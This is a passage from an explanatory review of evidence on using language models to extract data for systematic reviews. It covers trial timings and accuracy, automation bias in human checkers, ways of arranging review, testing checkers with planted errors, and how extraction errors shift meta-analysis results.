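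The other two tests used general-purpose models. For *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised crossover trial at Japan's national reference centre for emerging infections. Five reviewers completed 20 forms on mpox articles, using summaries from OpenAI's o3 for nine of the forms. For *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025) built a custom version of ChatGPT and tried it on 20 studies from two reviews.

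| Test | Time without AI | Time with AI and a person | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI and a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrialMind | – | 63.4% less | – | 23.5% higher |
| LEADS | 113.9 seconds per task | 83.3 seconds per task | 80% | 85% |
| o3 summaries | 34.5 minutes per article | 27.5 minutes per article | 100% | 100% |
| Custom ChatGPT | 36 minutes per study | 13.4 minutes per study | Not reported | Not reported |

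The two randomised tests, LEADS and the o3 trial, found time savings of about a quarter, while the other two each found savings of more than 60%. The tasks differed too much to attribute this gap to study design alone, but small tests without randomisation are easily skewed. In the TrialMind study, for example, a participant who happened to get five shorter articles with the AI would have appeared much faster using it.

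LEADS saved about 30 seconds on each of the four tasks per publication, or two minutes in total. Participants noted that its answers had flaws and needed checking, but helped them find the relevant information in the article quickly.

The o3 trial provides little evidence on accuracy. One specialist, the paper's first author, judged whether the completed summaries conveyed the articles' meaning, without knowing which summaries had involved AI. Nobody compared individual numbers with a reference standard. Even if every judgement was right, nine correct results out of nine are compatible with an error rate of up to 28%.

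Its time saving is also uncertain. After adjustment for differences between reviewers and papers, the forms with AI took 7.9 minutes less, but the confidence interval ran from 1.5 minutes more to 17.3 minutes less (P = .099). Two features of the design may partly explain this. In both conditions, the reviewers also had to assess each article and propose a clinical action without AI. The software also passed only the first 10,000 characters of each article to o3. The articles averaged 3,365 words, so o3 probably received about half of a typical one, possibly without its main results.

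Sercombe and colleagues compared their custom ChatGPT with one person working alone. The time saved would have been larger if they had also timed a second person checking the manual extraction. The 13 minutes of human checking are harder to interpret, because they did not report how accurate ChatGPT's entries were afterwards. Before the check, ChatGPT agreed with human extractors on 91.45% of fields in one review and 89.31% in the other, but on only 77.5% of statistical results. Its most common error was to enter "not specified" for information that was in the article. It also confused similar numbers, such as the sample sizes at baseline and follow-up. A person could miss many such errors in 13 minutes, especially if they tend to trust a machine's answers (automation bias).

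### The case for leaving people out

If a model extracts data more accurately than people do, a human check could waste time or even make the data worse. The strongest support for this view comes from otto-SR, which Cao (2025) presented in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* as a way to automate the whole review process, from search to analysis. In a test on 4,495 data points from 495 studies, otto-SR was correct for 93.1% and graduate-level researchers for 79.7%. At a conference in May 2026, Cao called the performance "superhuman". He reported that the system had reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, work that would traditionally take about 12 work-years.

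The comparison shows that otto-SR was more accurate than those researchers, but not whether a human check of its output would have helped, because that requires comparing the same output with and without a check. At 93.1% accuracy, about 310 of the 4,495 data points were wrong. The researchers' accuracy was also about nine percentage points lower than that of the human-only arm in Gartlehner's study, so the size of otto-SR's advantage depends partly on which people it is compared with.

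People also checked the extractions in the Cochrane updates. According to the revised abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people reviewed all discrepancies, and the new meta-analyses used extractions that people had verified. These analyses made the result statistically significant in two reviews and removed significance in one. The two days presumably cover only the time the software needed. The updates are therefore better evidence for fast extraction followed by careful verification than for extraction without people.

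Without human checking, accuracy also varies greatly between sets of trials. An open-source system built on GPT-4o was correct for 96.3% of items in the ten drug trials that Gartlehner's team had used, but for only 61.6% of items in five newer trials of therapy for insomnia. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 raised accuracy on the insomnia trials to 75.3%. To reach 96.3% on the drug trials, the developers had the model extract four items at a time and then look again for any it had marked as missing. On a larger set of insomnia trials, this method reduced accuracy from 72.3% to 54.9%, because the model filled in almost every item that should have stayed empty.

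Other systems tested without human help also performed worse than otto-SR. Achterberg and colleagues report precision and recall above 0.8 for OpenExtract in a review of digital health, which they consider good enough to call automatic extraction effective. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, the AI's average accuracy was 72.93%, and it made at least one error in every study. It got 25.37% of the cost data wrong, a serious problem in a review about costs. Oami and colleagues tested three models from 2024, which extracted 27.8% to 80.7% of outcome data without error, compared with 81.6% to 92.4% of background data.

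Several research teams have replied to the case for full automation by proposing a smaller role for people:

- *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* concludes that models should assist reviewers, not replace them, particularly where a task requires completeness or detailed interpretation.
- Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that AI replace the second of two independent extractors. One person extracts the data, an AI tool does the same, and another person reconciles the two versions. In their tests, Elicit and ChatGPT scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and F1, and 4% of the extracted data were invented.
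- Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, would have experts define the standard of evidence, models cross-check repeated extractions, and researchers resolve only the disputed cases.

The second proposal best protects against a checker accepting the model's errors, because a person reads the article before seeing the model's answer, but it saves the least work. The third saves the most work, but it relies on models disagreeing when they are wrong, and they often agree.

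### Results with newer models

All the timed comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier. More recent tests measure mainly what models do without people. In the study of repeat knee ligament surgery by Vivekanantha and colleagues, the counts for each model work out as follows:

| Grade | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| Partly correct | 8.1% | 9.6% |
| Incorrect | 6.5% | 5.5% |

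These figures look similar to those of much older models, but the scoring was strict about missing details. The variation between articles is more informative. Both models were fully correct for 89.6% of items in the easiest of the eight studies and 60.4% in the hardest. The figure was 68.8% for the section on the second operation, where a study may describe two sets of grafts, tunnels and fixation methods. The surgical resident who graded the entries knew they came from the models, which could have influenced borderline grades.

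Vivekanantha and colleagues recommend using the two models for a first pass before human verification, but they did not test the verification step. Romanov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Most of the leading models they tested extracted data well from articles that researchers supplied, but some handled scientific context poorly. When the models also had to find the articles, they missed references or produced fake ones.

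Better models would leave fewer errors to find, so each hour of checking would correct fewer of them. If the remaining errors are subtle, such as a number taken from the wrong analysis, checkers may also find a smaller share of them. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 study and the planned CESAR trials may provide the first useful measurements of these effects.

### Costs that the timings leave out

AI assistance saves time overall only if the 41 minutes saved per study add up to more than any extra preparation time. With 20 hours of extra preparation, a review would need about 29 studies to break even. The six reviews in Gartlehner's study had an average of 10 or 11 studies, so each saved about seven hours in total. The investigators measured the AI-assisted team's time, and the tasks listed for that team include prompt writing, so the measured time may already include part of the preparation.

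Writing definitions and running pilots take up much of this time. People extracting data without AI need to do both too, so only the additional work should count as time added by the AI. For the Claude Sonnet 4.6 study, every member of the research team will first extract data from ten trials independently. They will then meet to settle differences, revise the codebook and adjust the prompts. If all five people in the study design take part, that is 50 extractions before the comparison starts. Sercombe and colleagues wrote five versions of their prompt and tested each change on practice manuscripts. The 13.4 minutes per study do not include this work. According to Kosuri and colleagues, EviStreams also requires a reviewer to approve the structure of the extraction program before it runs.

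Some of this work may take less effort in future. Romanov and colleagues found that models given simple instructions could write their own prompts, which were almost as effective as prompts written by experts. Someone still has to decide what each data item means and whether the pilot results are acceptable.

Training and technical support add to the work. Participants in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial had to complete training in two software systems before joining a pair, and the reported times per article cover only extraction and checking. Ishikane and colleagues made their software freely available, but note that setting it up requires skills in programming and prompt engineering. Users also have to download each PDF by hand.

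The models cost very little to run. Vivekanantha and colleagues paid $3.22 to process eight studies with both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, about 40 cents per study. GPT-5.2 took 27 minutes for all eight, and Gemini 3 Pro took 36. If a reviewer earns $40 an hour, 41 minutes of work costs about $27, so even a much more expensive model would save money if it cut a few minutes of human time. Commercial platforms add subscription fees.

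Adjudication could add more time than any of these. The 41 minutes are for a procedure in which one person checks the model's entries and nobody compares them with a second extraction. A team that uses AI as one of two independent extractors must also resolve the differences between them. In Gartlehner's study, the two arms disagreed on 22.8% of items, or about 34 per study, even after a person had checked each arm. Resolving these at one minute per item would take about 34 minutes. EviStreams uses two reviewers and an adjudicator, so each study requires up to three people even after a model has filled in the form.

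Large reviews could save the most time. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports that people needed about a year to extract data from 536 papers on simulations of COVID-19. On average, they agreed with each other on only 74% of the data. Saving 41 minutes on each paper would free about 366 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work. A review of 50 studies would save 34 hours. An analysis cited by Wang and colleagues found that a systematic review takes an average of 67.3 weeks and five people, so faster extraction alone would shorten most reviews only slightly.

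## Why checkers miss errors and how review can be arranged to catch them

Unlike someone extracting data from scratch, a person who checks a pre-filled form sees an answer before reading the article, and two common tendencies make a wrong answer hard to reject. Automation bias is accepting a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, even when better information is available. Anchoring is being pulled towards a value one has already seen. Suppose the form for the invented heart failure trial should give the number of deaths in the drug arm by 12 months, but gives the six-month count of 7. A checker who accepts the 7 without opening the article shows automation bias. A checker who opens the article, sees counts of both 7 and 12, and chooses 7 because it matches the form shows anchoring.

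Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They describe two kinds of error caused by automation bias. A person commits an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion without checking it elsewhere, as when a checker accepts a wrong number the model extracted. A person commits an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when a checker leaves "not reported" in place although the article gives the number. Earlier reviews they cite found that people trust a system more readily when its output is hard to verify. A more accurate system can also make its users less critical, so checkers may become less alert as models improve.

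### How a highlight narrows the search

A source link makes it easier to verify that a passage contains a value, but not to find out whether another passage contains a better one. In a 2026 commentary, *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, Macnamara argues that even a model that only locates passages may lead researchers to favour the highlighted text over the rest. If the model also extracts the value, the researcher has even less direct contact with the article.

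This matters most for omissions, which usually have no highlight, and for context errors, where the evidence against the highlighted number is elsewhere, perhaps in the next row or in a footnote that defines the population.

In a 2024 test of two models that assessed risk of bias in randomised trials, the models had found the right evidence but misjudged it in 57% of their errors, according to Macnamara. In the other 43%, they had misidentified or missed the critical evidence. A checker who read only the passages the models had chosen could correct the errors of judgement but would have little chance of finding the rest.

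The researchers who ran that test were more optimistic. They concluded, as quoted in Applied Clinical Trials, that scrutinising the models' reasons and comparing several assessments allowed researchers to correct nearly all errors. But they were looking for mistakes because they were testing the models, and having several assessments let them check the first against the others.

Macnamara also warns of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which people believe they have considered everything when they have seen only what the AI presented. A careful reviewer may consult a trial's supplement, its registration record and earlier versions of the report. A model that receives one PDF can fill in every field without any of these, and the completed form doesn't show that they were left out.

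### Reviewers who see a machine's judgement first

The closest experiments in evidence synthesis used RobotReviewer, a machine learning tool that predates current language models. It rates a trial's risk of bias as low or "high/unclear" on four points, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were receiving, and highlights the supporting text in the PDF. The task resembles data extraction with source links, but it requires more judgement and involves no outcome numbers.

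*Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of 41 volunteers, most of whom had worked on systematic reviews. Each assessed four articles in random order, two with RobotReviewer's suggestions and two without. The volunteers kept 301 of RobotReviewer's 328 judgements (91%). They left the text it highlighted unchanged in 202 cases (62%), edited it in 113 and replaced it entirely in 13. With the suggestions, the average time per article was 8% lower (755 seconds instead of 824), or 25% lower after adjustment for differences between volunteers.

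Soboczenski and colleagues take the edits and the modest time saving as signs that the volunteers were thinking about the suggestions, since people who just clicked "accept" would have finished much faster. This inference is reasonable, but it does not show that the volunteers caught the tool's errors. Because the study had no reference standard, we can't tell whether the tool was right 91% of the time and the volunteers were careful, or the tool was right 80% of the time and the volunteers accepted more than half of its errors. One volunteer worried that reviewers would focus only on the suggested text. On average, the tool had suggested 90% of the text in the final highlights, which could mean either that its suggestions were good or that the volunteers looked at little else.

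*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a randomised trial that measured accuracy in working review teams. One of the two reviewers of each study, chosen at random, received a form that RobotReviewer had filled in, and the other received a blank form. Assessments were accurate 88.8% of the time with the pre-filled form and 90.2% with the blank one. The paper concludes that assistance was no worse, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.3 percentage points worse to 6.5 points better. Only seven of the 15 recruited teams completed the trial, with 145 studies, and the average time saving of 1.4 minutes could be due to chance.

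The trial makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely, but its average could hide the harm done by wrong suggestions. Correct suggestions in a pre-filled form can help checkers while wrong ones mislead them, and the two effects may cancel out.

Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, tested RobotReviewer in two reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Six reviewers assessed 26 trials and were told to read the tool's judgements while making their own. They accepted 83% of the tool's judgements, and 81% of individual reviewers' judgements survived discussion between paired reviewers. Jardim and colleagues conclude that the tool was as accurate as a human reviewer. But anchoring on the tool's judgements would also produce high agreement, and the study could not separate accuracy from anchoring because neither project leader wanted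 a comparison without the tool.

In the Norwegian study, nearly half of the changes to the tool's judgements concerned whether the people who measured the outcomes knew which treatment each participant had received. The reviewers corrected each other least on this question. People and the tool therefore seem to have had trouble with different questions, which makes a human check worthwhile.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

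Experimenters can measure automation bias directly by controlling when the advice is wrong. The clearest results come from clinical tasks, not data extraction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

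| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group lost 37 percentage points. According to the review, the figures don't apply directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

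Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment closer to checking a language model's text, a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission. For each of these, 13 to 15 physicians failed to address the problem adequately. Seven to nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four physicians per draft edited it but left the problem in place. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

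*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. The article also notes that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Romeo and Conti reach a similar conclusion. Unlike such an explanation, a source link leads to text that the model did not write, but a plausible quote may reassure a checker in much the same way.

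Not every study finds that clinicians copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in ordinary clinical practice. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This suggests that physicians did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale, but the analysis compared whole notes and did not test how physicians responded to wrong advice.

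Unlike the radiologists, data checkers can usually look up the answer in the article, so a wrong suggestion should do less damage in data extraction when the link leads to the correct number. Checkers have less protection when the link leads to a plausible number in the wrong row.

### Two reviewers who see the same pre-fill

The usual way to catch a checker's errors is to add a second checker, which works best when the two make different mistakes. In EviStreams, two reviewers complete the form for each study without seeing each other's entries, and an adjudicator resolves their differences, but both reviewers start from the same AI pre-fill. Kosuri and colleagues acknowledge that this design keeps one reviewer's entry from anchoring the other but does not hide the model's entry from either. If the pre-fill is 7 deaths and both reviewers accept it, the software marks the field as agreed and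 the adjudicator has no conflict to resolve.

Suppose half of a model's errors can be seen in the highlighted passage, and the other half only by reading elsewhere in the article. If each reviewer catches 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, each catches 60% of the errors overall.

| | Visible errors caught | Hidden errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
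| Two reviewers | 99% | 51% | 75% |

Two such reviewers catch 75% of the errors here, and almost all the errors they miss are hidden ones. If all errors were equally hard to find, they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). Even the 75% figure assumes that the reviewers miss hidden errors independently of each other. If the same wrong number anchors both of them, the second reviewer catches fewer of the errors the first one missed.

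The shared pre-fill also affects adjudication. EviStreams shows the adjudicator the model's entry next to those of both reviewers. If one reviewer accepted the model's 7 and the other entered 12, the adjudicator sees 7 twice and 12 once, although both 7s may come from a single reading of the article. The platform reports how often the reviewers agreed, but two reviewers who accepted every pre-filled value would agree perfectly, so high agreement is not evidence of accuracy here.

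Correcting a value takes more effort than accepting it, because the reviewer has to attach a new supporting quote. A system could reduce this difference by asking the reviewer to enter the arm and time point before accepting an outcome value. Romeo and Conti favour designs that require active verification, because they found that more effort on verification reduces complacency. Reminding reviewers that they are responsible may not help. Macnamara cites research in which people who felt more responsible for an outcome relied more on an algorithm's decisions.

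### Four ways to arrange the review

Review teams can combine people and a model in four main ways. In each example, the model has entered 7 deaths for the drug arm of the invented trial instead of the correct 12.

1. One person verifies the pre-fill. The checker sees the 7, follows the link to the six-month row, and accepts or corrects the value. Nobody finds the error unless the checker notices the time point.
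2. Two people verify the pre-fill. Each sees the 7 and decides alone, and an adjudicator resolves any difference. One alert reviewer is enough to expose the error.
3. A person extracts first and then sees the model's answer. The person reads the article and enters 12. The software saves this entry before it reveals the 7, and the same person goes back to the article to decide between them.
4. A person and a model extract independently, and another person adjudicates. The first person enters 12 and the model enters 7. Someone who produced neither value compares both with the article.

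The last two arrangements do not depend on anyone suspecting the 7, because the mismatch exposes the error. They also expose the person's mistakes. For example, if the person overlooks the number of withdrawals and the model finds it, the two entries differ. Neither arrangement exposes an error that the person and the model both make.

| Arrangement | Errors it can expose | Errors likely to remain | Human work per study |
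|---|---|---|---|
| One person verifies | Invented and miscopied values, and others if the checker reads beyond the link | Omissions and context errors | One check |
| Two people verify | The same types, with a second chance to notice each | Errors that the same link hides from both | Two checks and adjudication |
| Person first, model revealed afterwards | Any error that only the person or only the model makes | Shared errors and mismatches the person resolves wrongly | One extraction and a second look at mismatches |
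| Person and model independently, then adjudication | Any error that only the person or only the model makes | Shared errors and mismatches the adjudicator resolves wrongly | One extraction and adjudication by another person |

Compared with dual independent extraction by people, verifying a model's pre-filled answers replaces both full extractions with one or two checks. Having a person and a model extract independently saves one of the two human extractions but still requires an adjudicator. Showing the person the model's answer after they have extracted the data themselves removes the need for a second person. This saves little or no time compared with one person extracting alone, so its benefit over that method is accuracy.

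People who resolve mismatches between their own data extraction and the model's may defer to the model or defend their own entry. Macnamara calls the second tendency algorithmic aversion, meaning that people avoid relying on algorithms even when the algorithms outperform them. An adjudicator who does not know which entry came from the model is less likely to do either.

The RobotReviewer trial in working review teams suggests a compromise in which one reviewer receives the pre-filled form and the other a blank one. This saves the first reviewer some time and still gives the team one reading that the model has not influenced. A team could reserve this arrangement, or extraction entirely without the model, for the outcome numbers and have one person verify the study characteristics.

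Macnamara proposes an experiment that would help teams choose how to use AI. Skilled researchers would be randomly assigned to code the same review with AI as an assistant, AI as an independent second coder, AI as a judge, or no AI. Macnamara expects people to defer more to a second coder or a judge than to an assistant, because those roles imply more authority. If so, the two extractions could lose their independence again when a person reconciles them.

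### Language models as second extractors

Two studies from 2025 tested whether ChatGPT or Elicit could replace the second independent extractor. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, asked GPT-4o 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. They asked every question from two accounts and compared the 484 answers with data that two people had extracted and agreed on.

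The team decided in advance that a model would need to answer everything correctly to serve as the only reviewer. To serve as a second reviewer, it would need at least 80% correct answers and less than 10% false ones. GPT-4o met the standard for a second reviewer, with 92.4% correct and 5.2% false. The work took 3.5 hours, compared with 25 to 30 hours for the human reviewers. GPT-4o gave false answers more often when the article did not report the information. Its two runs earned the same grade for 98.2% of reported items but only 77.2% of unreported ones.

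Jensen and colleagues compare the model's 5.2% error rate with the human error rates from Buscemi's 2006 experiment, which were about three times as high. The comparison favors the model because the 5.2% excludes incomplete or missing answers. With these included, 7.6% of answers were unsatisfactory. The human rates also come from a different set of trials.

Helms Andersen and colleagues compared the errors that Elicit and GPT-4o made when each performed 90 extractions from 30 articles. Elicit made 10 errors and GPT-4o made 14. Both tools got the same item wrong four times, but they made the same error only once. Most of the errors made only by GPT-4o involved running text, while most of those made only by Elicit involved tables. The team classed seven extractions as confabulations. Five of these gave a number found nowhere in the article, one contained a mislabelled value, and one contained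 a calculation from the wrong numbers.

Helms Andersen and colleagues counted a model's answer as correct if it lacked only one data point. They reasoned that the human extractor would already have that value, so someone would only need to confirm it. This makes sense if a person extracts the data independently, but if the person only verifies what the model pre-filled, nobody has extracted the missing value and the omission could end up in the final table. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on whether a person also extracts the data or only checks the model's output.

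Comparing a model's extraction with a human's misses the errors that both make. Neither study measured how often the model made the same mistake as an individual human extractor, since both compared the model with the version the reviewers had already agreed on. Researchers who still have the two reviewers' separate entries could calculate this overlap without new extraction. Both studies used models from 2024, which probably make more errors than current ones.

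A team can also lose independence before extraction begins. Macnamara notes that a user who repeatedly revises prompts in response to a model's output may be training it to agree. If the first extractor refines the prompts until the model's answers match their own, the model may repeat that person's misreading of a definition. Another team member could write the prompts, or the team could finalize them on pilot articles before anyone extracts data from the rest.

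### Measuring a checker with planted errors

A team can measure how well its checkers work by planting known errors in the pre-fill. Someone other than the checkers first confirms a set of values against the articles, then changes some of them and keeps a list of the changes. The changes and their links should resemble real mistakes. For example, that person might replace 12 deaths with 7 and link the 7 to the six-month row, or replace a reported number of withdrawals with "not reported". After the check, they count how many of the planted errors were corrected and restore the right values before any analysis.

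Suppose the planter adds 20 errors, five of each type, and the checker finds 15:

| Type of planted error | Planted | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong value | 5 | 5 |
| Context error | 5 | 3 |
| Omission | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 15 |

The estimated detection rate is 75%, but with only 20 errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If 10% of the model's entries were wrong and the checker reviewed every entry, 2.5% would still be wrong after review, with a range from about 0.9% to 4.9%.

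The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If the checker found 45 real errors in the same table, the table probably contained about 60 (45 ÷ 0.75), which would leave about 15. The confidence interval for the detection rate gives a range of about 4 to 43 remaining errors.

These estimates hold only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Nearly all the model errors that Kosuri and colleagues classified were omissions (about 46%) or values from the wrong context (about 54%). For that mix, the checker in the example would find only about 51% of errors (0.46 × 2/5 + 0.54 × 3/5). The checker would do far better on a test made up mostly of invented numbers, but a team would learn little from it about the errors that matter most. Five errors of each type are also too few to compare types reliably, so a team that wants a separate rate for each type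 needs a larger test.

The proportion of planted errors can change how people check. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong after the first ten mammograms, and in the patient message experiment, 22% were wrong. Checkers who meet errors that often may become more suspicious than they would be with a model that is wrong 5% of the time. In a realistic test, the errors are therefore mixed in among many correct values. The team can also count how many of those correct values the checker wrongly changed.

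### Clinical expertise and methodological training

Clinical experts and review methodologists can spot different errors. A cardiologist might notice that a death rate is implausibly high for mild heart failure, that a drug dose has the wrong unit, or that "cardiovascular death" and death from any cause are different outcomes. But 7 deaths among 120 patients is plausible, so clinical knowledge alone would not reveal that this is the six-month count.

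A person trained in review methods is more likely to check the time point against the protocol, ask whether the denominator includes everyone randomised, and notice a standard error in a field for standard deviations. They may not know whether two tumour classifications are equivalent or whether a treatment counts as standard care. Kosuri and colleagues design their system for both clinical experts, who extract the data, and methodologists, who need adjudication and agreement statistics.

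The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps reviewers catch errors. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors, and Macnamara cites research in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on decision aids. But in the Norwegian study, reviewers with at least ten years of experience and those with less than two made the same median number of corrections to RobotReviewer's judgements, one per trial. That comparison involved only six people, and the number of corrections does not show how many were right.

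Testing checkers on the review's own material is therefore better than relying on their titles or years of experience. A team could plant errors in a form, give it to both a clinician and a methodologist, and assign data items according to which errors each one finds. If both miss the context errors, the team has good reason to ask someone to extract the outcome numbers without seeing the pre-filled values.

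## How one uncorrected error changes a meta-analysis

Entering death counts under the wrong trial arms can erase a meta-analysis's main finding, whereas recording the wrong funder on an extraction form has no effect on the analysis. How much an error matters depends on how the analysis weights and combines the trials.

### Pooling three trials

Suppose three other invented trials compare a heart failure drug with placebo and count deaths after 12 months. If a of the n₁ patients on the drug died, and c of the n₂ patients on placebo, the team takes the natural logarithm of each trial's risk ratio:

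y = ln[(a/n₁) ÷ (c/n₂)]

On this scale zero means no difference, and a doubling of risk is as far from zero as a halving. The variance of y measures how much chance could have affected it:

v = 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₂

Each trial's weight is the inverse of its variance, w = 1/v. Because there are usually far fewer deaths than patients, the death terms 1/a and 1/c are the largest in v, and the weight depends mostly on how many people died.

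| Trial | Deaths, drug | Deaths, placebo | Risk ratio | y | v | w | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12/100 | 20/100 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 0.113 | 8.8 | 22% |
| B | 30/250 | 40/250 | 0.75 | −0.288 | 0.050 | 19.9 | 49% |
| C | 18/150 | 24/150 | 0.75 | −0.288 | 0.084 | 11.9 | 29% |

A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all trials estimate the same true effect. The pooled result is the weighted average of the y values, Σwy ÷ Σw, which is −0.336 here. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √Σw, or 0.157. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back from logarithms gives a pooled risk ratio of 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.97. The whole interval is below 1, so the drug appears to reduce deaths.

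### Swapping two numbers

Suppose a model swaps the death counts for trial A's two arms, entering 20 for the drug and 12 for placebo. The trial's risk ratio becomes 1.67 instead of 0.60. The pooled risk ratio rises to 0.89, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.21, and the benefit is no longer statistically clear.

The highlighted passage would contain both numbers, as with the swapped arms in the first invented trial, so a reviewer could miss the error. A second model could miss it too. For *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers planted errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources, then asked a model to check the data. The model missed a swap of two columns and a swap of rows, which together made 40 cells wrong, and cited page numbers to support the wrong values.

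When an error leaves the weights unchanged, as this swap does, its effect on the pooled result is simple to calculate:

change in pooled y = (w ÷ Σw) × error in the trial's y

Trial A's log risk ratio (y) is wrong by 1.022. Because the trial has 21.7% of the weight, the pooled y moves by 0.222, which multiplies the pooled risk ratio by 1.25. If trial A had only 2% of the weight, the same swap would change the pooled risk ratio by about 2%.

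The swap also makes the trials look inconsistent. Reviewers often measure inconsistency with I², which estimates the share of variation between results that reflects real differences between trials rather than chance. I² is calculated from Q = Σw(y − pooled y)², the weighted sum of squared differences between each trial's result and the pooled result. For k trials, I² is (Q − (k − 1)) ÷ Q, or zero if that is negative. The swap raises Q from 0.34 to 4.40 and I² from 0% to 55%.

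Many teams instead use a random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between trials and adds an estimate of that variation to each v. This makes the weights more equal, so errors in small trials affect the pooled result more. With the commonly used DerSimonian–Laird estimate, trial A's share of the weight grows to 28% after the swap, and the pooled risk ratio becomes 0.94 (0.58 to 1.50).

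### Reversed hospital admissions in a telemonitoring review

Kitsiou, Paré and Jaana (2013), in *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions*, audited 24 reviews of home telemonitoring, in which patients with chronic diseases send measurements such as weight and blood pressure to clinicians. For at least some of the reviews, they also compared the extracted data with the trial reports. They found a swap like this in a 2011 meta-analysis of heart failure trials by Clarke and colleagues, which had reversed one trial's figures for heart failure hospital admissions.

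| | Risk ratio for admission (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| Published, with the error | 0.73 (0.62 to 0.87) | 0% |
| Corrected | 0.78 (0.65 to 0.93) | 46% |

The audit does not label the two sets of figures, but it reports that the error made the effect look larger and I² smaller, so 0.78 is the corrected risk ratio. The direction of the change also implies that the trial recorded more admissions with telemonitoring than without it. The swap made the trial appear to favour telemonitoring and agree with the other trials.

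The corrected result is still statistically significant, and the estimated reduction in risk falls only from 27% to 22%. The change in I² may matter more. GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of evidence, allows reviewers to lower the rating when trials disagree, and the published analysis showed no sign of disagreement. Clarke and colleagues did not report extracting the data twice. Kitsiou, Paré and Jaana (2015), in *Effects of Home Telemonitoring Interventions on Patients With Chronic Heart Failure*, later gave the Clarke review two out of 11 points for methodological quality.

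### How often errors change pooled results

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of errors on a larger scale in their audit of reviews of adverse events. They reran 288 meta-analyses with corrected data:

| Change after correction | Meta-analyses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effect changed by 20% or more | 37 | 12.8% |
| Effect changed by 50% or more | 13 | 4.5% |
| Direction reversed | 10 | 3.5% |
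| Statistical significance gained or lost | 19 | 6.6% |

Most of the errors made little difference, but some were severe. In one meta-analysis, correction reduced the odds ratio from 3.82 (1.27 to 11.45) to 0.93 (0.63 to 1.37), and a clear increase in harm disappeared. Errors in these reviews did not consistently favour one conclusion. Corrections made 151 effects smaller and 137 larger, and ten results gained statistical significance while nine lost it.

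All 288 meta-analyses contained errors, so these percentages would be lower for meta-analyses in general. But Xu and colleagues had to leave out every meta-analysis with an ambiguous error, where nobody could determine the right number, so the effect of those errors is unknown. They also studied adverse events, which are often rare. If two patients die in one arm and one in the other, missing a single death can reduce the risk ratio from 2 to 1.

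Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated the first meta-analysis in each of ten reviews from November 2020. Two researchers screened the articles, extracted the data and calculated the results without seeing the original ones. They then investigated every difference and corrected their own mistakes. Hamilton and colleagues also applied their criteria to three earlier audits:

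| Audit | Pooled estimate or interval width changed by more than 10% | Direction or significance changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues, irritable bowel syndrome | 31% | 25% |
| *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* | 50% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 42% | Less than 10% |
| Hamilton and colleagues | 50% | 0% |

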